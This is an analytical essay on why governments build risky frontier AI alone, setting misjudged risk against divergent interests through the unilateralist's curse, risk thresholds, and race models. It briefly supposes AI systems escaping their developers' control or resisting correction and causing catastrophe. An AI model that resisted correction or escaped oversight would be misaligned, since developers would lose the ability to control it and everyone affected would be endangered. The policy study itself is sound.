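# Honest Misjudgment or Divergent Interests: Why States Go Ahead Alone with Risky Frontier AI

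## Why the reason for a state's decision matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few countries can assemble the data centers, advanced chips and skilled researchers needed to build them, and the United States and China are ahead of the rest. No international body can forbid either of them to train or release a system, so each can make a unilateral decision, meaning a choice to build or deploy that one state can carry out whatever the others think. Some of the dangers cross borders. The gravest is loss of control, in which an AI system that nobody can stop acts against its developers' wishes and harms all states.

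A state that goes ahead with an AI system others consider too dangerous may have misjudged a risk that it wants to avoid as much as anyone does. Or it may have judged the risk correctly and decided that the gain is worth it, and outsiders cannot tell which from the act alone.

Two papers illustrate this with an older problem, the possibility that one country will spray reflective sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations able to do it. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost one degree. All twenty want what is best for the world, so the twentieth most likely misjudged the costs or benefits. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance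 of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) starts from the low price of spraying, perhaps eight billion dollars a year, which any determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. A government whose coast is flooding or whose crops are failing might cool the planet to suit its own needs and leave other countries to bear the side effects, without having made any mistake. Better evidence might stop the nation in the first example, but it would not give the government in the second a reason to stop.

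### What drives the decision

A state's decision to go ahead depends on how likely it thinks catastrophe is, what it would gain or lose from each outcome, how much risk it will accept for a given gain, and what it expects its rival to do.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states act on the risk they perceive, and perceptions of AI risk differ even among specialists. They cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome such as permanent loss of control. Two governments advised by different members of that group could honestly reach very different estimates.

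Payoffs are the values a state puts on success, catastrophe and holding back. States can agree on every fact and still have different payoffs. A state that expects AI to bring it military superiority has more to gain than one that expects cheaper public services.

Risk tolerance is how much danger an actor accepts for a given gain, separate from how likely it thinks the danger is. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, illustrates how much it can change a decision. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity for every year of use. He then varies how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people grow richer, which is economists' usual measure of risk aversion. If it falls slowly (logarithmic utility), the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for consumption 55 times higher.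 If it falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the best choice is to run the same AI, with the same annual risk, for only four and a half years, for a total risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the risk figures, and the results depend heavily on them. At 2% a year, even the more risk-tolerant society never starts using the AI. He also expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than rich ones, because extra income is worth more to them. If governments reason the same way, a poor state and a rich one could read the same safety evidence and decide differently.

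Expectations about the rival come last. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Their basic model gives both countries the same payoffs, information and view of the risk. They list differences in each of these as a separate limitation of the model, and note that each could change what the countries do.

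### Common value and private value

Auction theorists distinguish between bidders who disagree about the facts and bidders who want different things. Suppose that several companies bid for the right to drill in an unexplored tract of land. Nobody knows how much oil lies underneath, but the amount is the same whoever wins. The tract therefore has a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to every bidder, and the companies differ only in their estimates. Each company pays for its own seismic tests and would probably revise its estimate if it saw a competitor's results, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020).

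Now suppose that several people bid for a painting that they want to hang at home and don't plan to resell. The painting has a private value, meaning that it is worth different amounts to different bidders even when they all know everything about it, because each values it for the pleasure of looking at it. A bidder who learns that someone else adores the painting has no reason to like it more.

When companies bid for an oil tract, the one with the most optimistic geologists tends to win and to overpay. Bostrom and colleagues extended this effect from auctions to well-meaning actors and called it the unilateralist's curse. A painting at auction, by contrast, goes to the person who wants it most, and that person has no reason to regret buying it.

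Most real cases combine a value that is the same for everyone with one that differs between bidders. *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account for general readers, gives the example of an energy company bidding for natural gas. The company cares about the size of the reservoir, which is the same for every bidder, and the cost of extraction, which depends on its own technology. In frontier AI, the likelihood that a given system will escape its developers' control is a matter of fact, like the size of the reservoir, so one state's test results are relevant to every other state's estimate. How much a government would value a lead in AI, or dread a rival's lead, depends more on the government itself, as the cost of extraction depends on the company.

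### The decision rule

A short formula combines these elements. Let p be the probability of catastrophe as the state sees it. The state gains B if the project succeeds, loses D if it ends in catastrophe, and gets O if it holds back. On average, going ahead is worth (1 − p)B − pD, so the state proceeds if

(1 − p)B − pD > O

and solving for p gives

p < (B − O) / (B + D).

The right-hand side is the state's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still go ahead. The threshold rises with the prize and falls if the state comes to see catastrophe as worse or holding back as more attractive. Risk tolerance has no separate term because B, D and O already measure how much each outcome matters to the state, and a more cautious state assigns the same disaster a larger D relative to B. The state's expectations about its rival affect the threshold mainly through O.

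When O is 0, only the ratio of D to B matters. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same formula for a state whose rival holds back. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner computed a threshold from a model of economic growth. In one of their scenarios, AI raises growth to 30% a year, but a system that resists correction could cause human extinction 50 years later. A planner acting for everyone's benefit should then build the AI only if the probability that it resists correction is below 1.2%.

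Two invented states show what the rule implies. The true risk is 20%, and each state gets 0 if it holds back, as though it had no rival. (The B in the formula is the gain from success and has nothing to do with the name of State B.)

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from success (B) | 10 | 30 |
| Loss from catastrophe (D) | 90 | 70 |
| Payoff from holding back (O) | 0 | 0 |
| Risk threshold | 10% | 30% |
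| Risk as the state sees it | 2% | 20% |
| Decision on that belief | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Decision knowing the true risk | Holds back | Goes ahead |

State A believes going ahead is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90, or 8. Once it learns the true risk, the same sum comes to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10, and it stops. State B's sum is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70, or 10. A briefing on the evidence would not change that result, because State B had the risk right from the start.

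Other states can still get State B to hold back by changing its payoffs. Either a reward worth more than 10 for holding back or a penalty of more than 10 for going ahead would be enough. A penalty of more than 8 would also stop State A, but it would cause a confrontation that a briefing might have avoided. So a government that mistakes one kind of state for the other either presents evidence that has no effect or starts an unnecessary confrontation.

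Real governments are harder to classify than this. A government with a lot to gain may sincerely convince itself that the danger is low. This motivated belief makes p depend partly on B.

### A harm to all, a prize for one

Losing control of an AI system would harm the state that built it along with everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) draws this conclusion from the argument for racing. People who want the United States to build superintelligent AI first, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect it to give its owner complete dominance over countries without it. If a technology can overpower a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it threatens the survival of even a superpower that built it.

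The gains may be much less evenly spread. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also both proclaimed the value of AI for global competition. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins." That same month, his government and China's agreed to open a dialogue on AI risks and benefits.

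Formal models of the race have the same lopsided structure. In Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, winner and loser both bear the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rival firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The models differ in how much the loser gets. Tan puts it near zero, on the view that the first state to build AI more capable than people at all mental work would dominate the others militarily and economically. Abraham and colleagues give the loser a positive payoff, because the technology spreads. Roussel and colleagues let the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything. These are all assumptions, and they matter because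 the less the loser gets, the lower O is for a state that holds back while its rival builds, and the higher that state's risk threshold.

The rule shows why a harm that falls on everyone may not restrain everyone. Suppose State A has learned the true risk of 20%, but State B is building anyway. Holding back now leaves State A with a 20% chance of losing 90, so O drops from 0 to −18 and the threshold rises from 10% to 28%. If State A's own project would add nothing to the danger and could still bring the full gain of 10, State A now goes ahead despite knowing the risk. It holds back only if joining in would push the total risk above 28%.

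Tan reaches the starker result that once a race is under way, even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters nobody. Each player faces the same loss from a catastrophe whether it waits or deploys, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Roussel and colleagues find, by contrast, that a state which fears catastrophe enough will pause even while its rival races. The difference depends largely on whether one side's restraint lowers the danger when the other side continues. Tan assumes that it does not, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow a country with a large lead to pause and still be likely to win. Their assumption suits a race with a clear leader, and Tan's is more plausible when the two sides are level and the slower one cannot catch up.

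### Three positions

Writers on the subject disagree about which of these drivers matters most, and their answers fall into three positions.

The first explanation is that states make honest mistakes. They all want to avoid the same catastrophe, but the one that goes ahead has underestimated the risk, as State A did. This theory comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who did not write about AI. The natural remedy is for states to share evidence before any of them acts.

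If states want different things, State B is the typical case. Its government understands the danger and accepts it for the prize, as the players in Tan's model do. Other states then have to bargain with it or deter it.

In the remaining case, states share an interest in restraint but distrust each other. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and hope that verifying what each side is doing can resolve it. State A faces this dilemma once it knows the true risk and sees a rival building frontier AI.

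## The case that states make honest mistakes

State A went ahead because it mistook a 20% risk for a 2% one. If other states could overrule it, the mistake would do no harm. When none can, the state that most underestimates the risk decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it makes harmful acts happen too often even when every actor means well.

One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England for hunting. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent example from biology. A single team synthesized horsepox,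 a relative of the smallpox virus, and published its genome, even though other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

The case of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is closer to AI. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which set the British bomb project in motion. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision to tell them was bad.

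### How the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose N actors can each carry out a project whose true value to the world is V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, the project should not happen, and a single actor rejects it with probability F(−V). Stopping the project takes a rejection from all N actors, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is

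1 − F(−V)^N.

If a project has a true value of −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error in estimating it. F(1) is 0.84, so a lone actor goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With two actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84², or 29%.

The result changes if the actors pool their evidence, meaning they combine it into one joint estimate before anyone acts. The best joint estimate in this model is the average of the individual estimates. Errors partly cancel in an average, so its standard deviation is 0.71 for two actors and 0.5 for four.

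| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts alone | Chance that the pooled estimate favors acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 20 | 97% | under 0.001% |

The last row matches the example of twenty nations able to cool the planet. Nobody in the model is foolish or biased, and the average estimate is right. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

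The curse is worst for projects that are mildly bad. If the true value is −2, the chance that one of two actors goes ahead falls from 29% to less than 5%. The curse could still matter for a catastrophe, because the result depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors, and estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor cares only about the common good and that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), includes a footnote about selfish actors. They can harm others because what is good for them is bad for everyone else, or because they overestimate how much an action will benefit them. Only the second case resembles the curse. The theory can therefore apply to selfish governments, as long as the outcome they are misjudging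 would be equally bad for all of them.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as the remedy. Under this principle, anyone who could act alone and aims at the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias toward action. They describe three ways to do this.

The most direct remedy is to share data and reasoning. In the table above, full sharing cuts the chance of a mistake from 29% to 8% for two actors and from 50% to 2% for four. They warn that sharing can be slow and costly, that spreading the information may be dangerous, and that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing.

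Actors who cannot talk to each other can each set a stricter threshold for going ahead. The reasoning comes from auctions, where an experienced bidder offers less than the estimated value because winning would mean that everyone else's estimate was lower. A state could likewise ask what the project is worth if every other state has looked at it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the values of possible projects are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors in the actors' estimates. Two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four actors only if it exceeds 1.

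For the project worth −1, these thresholds reduce the chance of a mistake from 29% to 12% with two actors and from 50% to 9% with four. They also prevent some good projects. If the true value were +1, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead would fall from almost certain to 94%.

The remaining method changes who decides, without changing anyone's beliefs. The actors might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and abide by the result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person in the group act, brings the chance of a mistake back down to the 16% of a lone actor. A majority vote among five actors lowers it to about 3%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until their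 conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced agreed guidelines.

Voting works less well with two actors, because a majority requires both, which gives each a veto. The chance that the bad project goes ahead falls to 2.5%, but a project worth +1 happens only 71% of the time, compared with 92% with pooling. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic actor decides. They mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and accept that some vetoes reflect national interests while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

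Who should vote is also open to dispute. A vote among the states able to build frontier AI would leave out nearly every country that a loss of control would harm. And a state has a weak claim to take part if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

Governments cannot rely on national law to solve this problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even if companies and researchers all obey their own country's rules, the problem reappears between nations, because the country that judges the project most favorably is the most likely to allow it. For AI, this means that a careful licensing system in one country would not protect that country from a project allowed by a more optimistic government elsewhere.

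### Why governments might be making this mistake

An AI system that nobody can control would harm its builder along with everyone else, so building one would be worth the same to every government, which makes it a common-value case. A government would go ahead only if it overestimated the chance of control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold this view in a strong form. On the book's website, they answer the question "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?" with "Not if they understand the threat." They point to North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. They argue that leaders take risks and start wars but don't seek their own destruction.

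They also argue, under the heading *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make it do what its builders intend. If they are right, AI meets the curse model's condition that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. They conclude that "the main impediment to stopping is world leaders failing to realize the danger."

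Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, takes a similar position in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. He believes most policymakers have heard only AI executives' stories of enormous profits.

The claim that only a mistaken state would go ahead is convincing if catastrophe is nearly certain, but much weaker if it is merely possible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try it. Under the decision rule, if holding back is worth 0, a state accepts a 5% risk unless it considers catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as success is good. At a 95% risk, it would go ahead only if it considered success more than 19 times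 as good as catastrophe is bad, and hardly any government would. Even State B, which knowingly accepts a 20% risk, would refuse risks well below 95%.

Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. A review of their book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that central claim unproven. The review said the claim depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. None of these questions is settled, so a government that estimates the risk at 5% is not making an obvious error.

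However, the curse can occur without an obvious error. In the model, every estimate is reasonable given what its holder knows, and the project still goes ahead too often. A more modest version of the argument therefore holds despite the review's criticism: when the evidence is this unclear, the government that goes ahead will tend to be one that underestimates the danger.

### How many states can decide

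The curse grows with the number of actors, and very few states can build frontier AI. Miotti notes how narrow the supply chain is. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the leading ones. In the standard example, the chance of a mistake is 16% if only one state can go ahead and 29% if two can. With two states, then, more than half of the risk comes from ordinary misjudgment, and the rest comes from the fact that either state can act alone.

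There may be more than two decision-makers, though. Several companies in each country develop frontier AI, and if their government does not restrain them, the most optimistic company decides whether the country goes ahead. Miotti also expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed until much smaller groups could build dangerous systems, possibly within a few years.

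States must also make a new judgment about each new generation of AI systems. If two states faced five such decisions, each about a project worth −1 and with independent errors each time, the chance of at least one mistake would be 82%. That figure is an upper limit, because a government that was too optimistic about one system will probably be too optimistic about the next.

### Errors that states share

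Governments read much of the same research and hear from many of the same experts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, provide a formula for this situation. They wrote it for groups of AI models that approve or reject proposals, but it covers any group of judges, including one in which a single approval is enough. Each judge's error has the form

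√ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε,

where W is an error that all the judges have in common, ε is the judge's own error, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and as ρ approaches 1 the whole group behaves like a single judge.

The table applies the formula to the project worth −1.

| Correlation | Two actors, each free to act | Two actors, pooled | Four actors, each free to act | Four actors, pooled |
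|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 8% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12% | 37% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors make the curse milder, because a second or third state is less likely to be wrong when the first is right. They also make pooling less useful, because states that have read the same reports have less to tell each other. With two states and a correlation of 0.5, pooling halves the chance of a mistake, whereas it would cut that chance by almost three-quarters if their errors were independent.

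Adding more participants does not solve this. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), another study of AI systems, shows that when estimators share part of their error, adding more of them can improve the joint estimate only up to a fixed limit. If states' errors had a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of states pooling their evidence would still misjudge the example project 8% of the time, no better than two states with independent errors.

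No one knows how strongly governments' errors correlate. Li and Hai measured the correlation for 28 language models, which cast more than 174,000 votes on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Among the freely downloadable models, pairs from different families had an average correlation of almost 0.6. This result may not apply to governments, which have their own sources, such as intelligence reports and safety tests that companies have not published. Such evidence makes errors more independent, which strengthens the curse but also gives states more to gain from sharing.

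A bias that all governments share is a harder problem. Suppose each government overestimates the value of the example project by 1, on top of its random error. The joint estimate is then zero on average, so it favors the harmful project half the time, however many governments take part. Comparing their estimates would not expose the bias. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) similarly notes that comparing AI judges can show which are more lenient than others, but not how far off they all are.

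Yudkowsky and Soares describe a shared bias. They think world leaders in general fail to see the danger, whereas in the curse model the typical estimate is correct and one actor strays from it. Bostrom and colleagues remarked in 2013 that widespread optimism could lead even a lone actor to go ahead with a very harmful project, and that this is a separate problem from the curse. The distinction matters for the United States and China because both are building frontier AI. The curse best explains a single state that goes ahead while others hold back. When all the leading states go ahead, a shared mistake fits the facts better, if mistakes explain it at all.

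Better evidence could still correct such a mistake, but it would have to come from beyond the governments' existing opinions. A serious accident, or a test that clearly showed an AI system escaping control, could change every government's estimate at once.

### Whether governments would correct for the curse

The model assumes that each actor relies on its own estimate and ignores everyone else's, but rational actors should anticipate the problem this creates. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently rational actors could manage the curse without even communicating. Some readers conclude that the curse applies only to irrational people and need not worry a competent government.

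In an example from the 2013 working paper, each actor sees a green light if a project seems good and a red one if it seems bad, and the light is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are four states, half of all projects are good, and a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good. If every state that sees a green light acts on it, 68% of bad projects go ahead.

A state with a green light that reasons more carefully will notice that its choice matters only if no other state acts. If the others follow their lights, their inaction means they all saw red. One green light against three red ones leaves a 10% chance that the project is good, so the state should hold back. But if every state reasons this way, none ever acts on a green light. A state can then learn nothing from the others' inaction about what they saw, so it again has reason to trust its own light.

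Each state can reduce the risk of a mistake by acting on a favorable assessment only some of the time. With four states, the best probability of acting is about 53%. A bad project then goes ahead 43% of the time instead of 68%, while a good one goes ahead 87% of the time instead of nearly always. As more states are added, the chance that a bad project goes ahead levels off at about 42% instead of approaching 100%. Rational caution therefore limits the curse, but a large risk remains as long as the states do not communicate.

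People often fail to reason even this far. Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, ran an experiment on why bidders overpay. Many participants did not think through what would follow if they won, and about as many failed to see that other people's actions reflect what those people know. Only a minority avoided both errors.

Governments have more time and more analysts than participants in an experiment, so they may be better at correcting their misjudgments. But to do so, they would have to treat another state's restraint as evidence of danger. A government that sees its rival building does not have that evidence, and may even take the rival's confidence as a sign that the risk is acceptable.

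### Institutions and successful mavericks

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but doubts that it matters often in practice. He argues that many cities could afford to spray sulfates into the upper atmosphere, but it seems very unlikely that one of them would start over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiations on problems such as pollution are long and tedious, but governments inevitably share information and estimates of the benefits during them.

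Other institutions make individual errors harmless, or even useful. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, which exists to catch such problems. Most entrepreneurs who back an idea that others consider worthless are wrong, but a market economy still benefits when they try.

Armstrong makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. Societies have little experience of such dangers and have not built protections against them. He named future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as a case where all three apply. His general point about institutions therefore offers little reassurance about future AI.

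A more radical objection is that acting alone has usually been good for the world. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who defied those around them with excellent results, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that society already discourages dissent through conformity, loyalty, lawsuits, imprisonment and loss of funding, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It recommends arguing about a project's specific harms instead.

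Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They doubt that their principle would have improved history, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that succeeded and forget those that failed. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that a bias toward acting alone brought them closer to the right balance. A commenter on the post adds that Ellsberg's colleagues were hardly neutral judges of the common good, because many of them had taken part in what the papers exposed.

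The successes also differ from frontier AI in how easily an error could have been reversed. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors could have stopped washing their hands, whereas nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. The existing pressures that the post describes as strong enough act on individuals. A court can imprison someone who leaks documents and a university can withdraw a researcher's funding, but neither has comparable power over the government of the United States or China.

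## The case that states want different things

A government could accept the evidence that an AI system might escape control and still build it, because it thinks losing to a rival would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He takes the danger seriously enough to expect that a country may need to slow down for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, and he thinks only a country with a healthy lead could do so. But he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." Once Washington and Beijing understand AI well enough to fear it, he argues, they will also realize that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all mental work.) In terms of the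 decision rule, evidence that raises p also raises B, so a briefing may leave a government just as determined to go ahead.

Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to be unstable because breaking it would be too tempting. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had agreed to have none, a secret program could have given one of them overwhelming power. He thinks a halt to AI would be as fragile as an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, because a lead of a few months could be decisive. He would rather see an alliance of democracies get about two years ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits and noninterference if it accepts safety rules.

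*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who wrote in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A country that holds back therefore cannot retaliate if its rival succeeds. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of "the other side getting it first."

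States go ahead alone partly because each side expects the other to cheat. On the divergent-interests view, each government would also rather run the risk than see the other win.

### The curse with differing preferences

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also holds when no state is mistaken. Suppose each state knows exactly what the project is worth to it, and these values vary around an average of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, as the states' estimates did before. A state goes ahead if its own value is above zero. The chance that at least one state goes ahead is still 29% with two states and 50% with four.

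The difference appears when the states pool their evidence. The table's middle column shows a mixed case, in which errors and preferences each account for half of the variance.

| Four states | All errors | Half and half | All preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one goes ahead alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least one goes ahead after pooling | 2% | 32% | 50% |

If the states differ only in their preferences, they can't learn anything from each other. Like someone who buys a painting to their own taste, the state that goes ahead has no reason to regret its choice. On average it gains about 0.5, while each state that would have held back loses about 1.3.

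A stricter threshold protects a well-meaning state from its own optimism, but when states want different things, it would only make a state give up something it really wants. A vote would still stop most harmful projects, but a state that lost would learn only that the others want something else. A bargain is more promising. When one of the four states goes ahead, the other three together lose almost 4, so they could compensate it with more than the 0.5 it stands to gain and still be better off.

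Governments' preferences probably overlap, since all of them value survival. A correlation of 0.5 between their preferences would lower the chance that at least one of four goes ahead from 50% to 37%, just as it did for errors. Pooling would still have no effect.

Weitzman's work on cooling the planet describes the same problem. Efforts to cut emissions suffer from free riders, countries that benefit from others' cuts without paying for their own. Spraying sulfates is so cheap that it creates the opposite problem, which Weitzman calls a free driver. Suppose one country wants no cooling, another wants one degree and a third wants two. The third country sprays until it gets two degrees, so the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone, even if all three use the same climate model.

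In frontier AI, the state with the highest risk threshold plays this role. If three states have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 30% and all agree that a system carries a 20% risk, the state with the 30% threshold builds it and exposes the others to the danger. But unlike cooling, which reaches every country no matter which one sprays, the gains from AI may go mainly to the builder, so the two more cautious states have a reason to join the race.

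### Where the differences could come from

The most obvious source of divergent interests is the size of the prize. If winning gave State A lasting power over every rival, and State A valued that at 30 instead of 10, its threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. Two states that value the prize equally can still be in conflict, because only one of them can have it.

A state that fears subordination expects a worse payoff from holding back. Suppose State A expects its rival to win safely if State A stops, and rates living under the rival's dominance at −30. Its threshold rises from 10% to 40%, although it values winning and catastrophe the same as before. How bad subordination looks depends on the rival. Aschenbrenner argues against letting China win because of its government's record, including mass detention of Uyghurs and surveillance of its citizens, and because he fears that a dictator with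 superintelligence could never be overthrown.

Leaders' interests may also differ from their countries', for example if they have short horizons and give little weight to distant harm. If catastrophe would come 50 years after deployment, as in Growiec and Prettner's scenario, a leader who discounts the future by 5% a year counts a loss of 90 as less than 8. State A's threshold would then be 56%. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that leaders may have a more personal motive, because rapid progress in AI might decide whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. The post's author replies that most government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, though heads of AI companies might. Neither offers evidence, so this motive remains speculative.

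States can differ in their tolerance for risk even when they agree on everything else, as in Jones's calculations, and governments have knowingly accepted shared dangers before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) notes that President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war nobody intended, but he wanted to be sure of stopping an invasion. His decision doesn't show whether he was unusually tolerant of risk or just thought defeat would be terrible.

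A state's willingness to gamble also depends on its position in the race, because a state that is behind has less to lose. Stafford and colleagues built a model to find out when such a state will gamble.

### A leader and a laggard

In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It then decides whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. Deploying a version at the limit of its knowledge gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both sides. A less powerful version is safer, and a state that reaches level 3 can win without any risk.

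Each side's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Both sides therefore consider disaster worse than defeat, and both know the risks. Under the decision rule, a state that is certain to lose if it waits, and certain to win if it deploys without a disaster, has a risk threshold of e. With an enmity of 0.6, it would accept up to a 60% chance of disaster to avoid defeat.

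Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A laggard at level 1 can deploy only an early, poorly understood version, and it does so if enmity is high and that version has a reasonable chance of winning. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy something equally capable at much lower risk, so the danger falls as it catches up. A laggard with little enmity or little chance of winning waits instead, and the race then becomes more dangerous as the gap closes.

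They also find that making a technology safer can increase the danger. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither uses its most powerful version before it has reached level 3. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, and only a larger cut would lower it. This is a problem for the view that states go ahead because they misjudge the risk, since here disaster becomes more likely when states learn, correctly, that the risk has fallen.

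Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model. The main results also hold with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But Stafford and colleagues assume enmity and do not measure it for any pair of countries. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might.

### The suicide region

Tan models the final stage of a race, when either side could deploy AGI at any moment. The longer a side spends on safety research, the more likely its system is to be safe. The first side to deploy pays the cost of the project.

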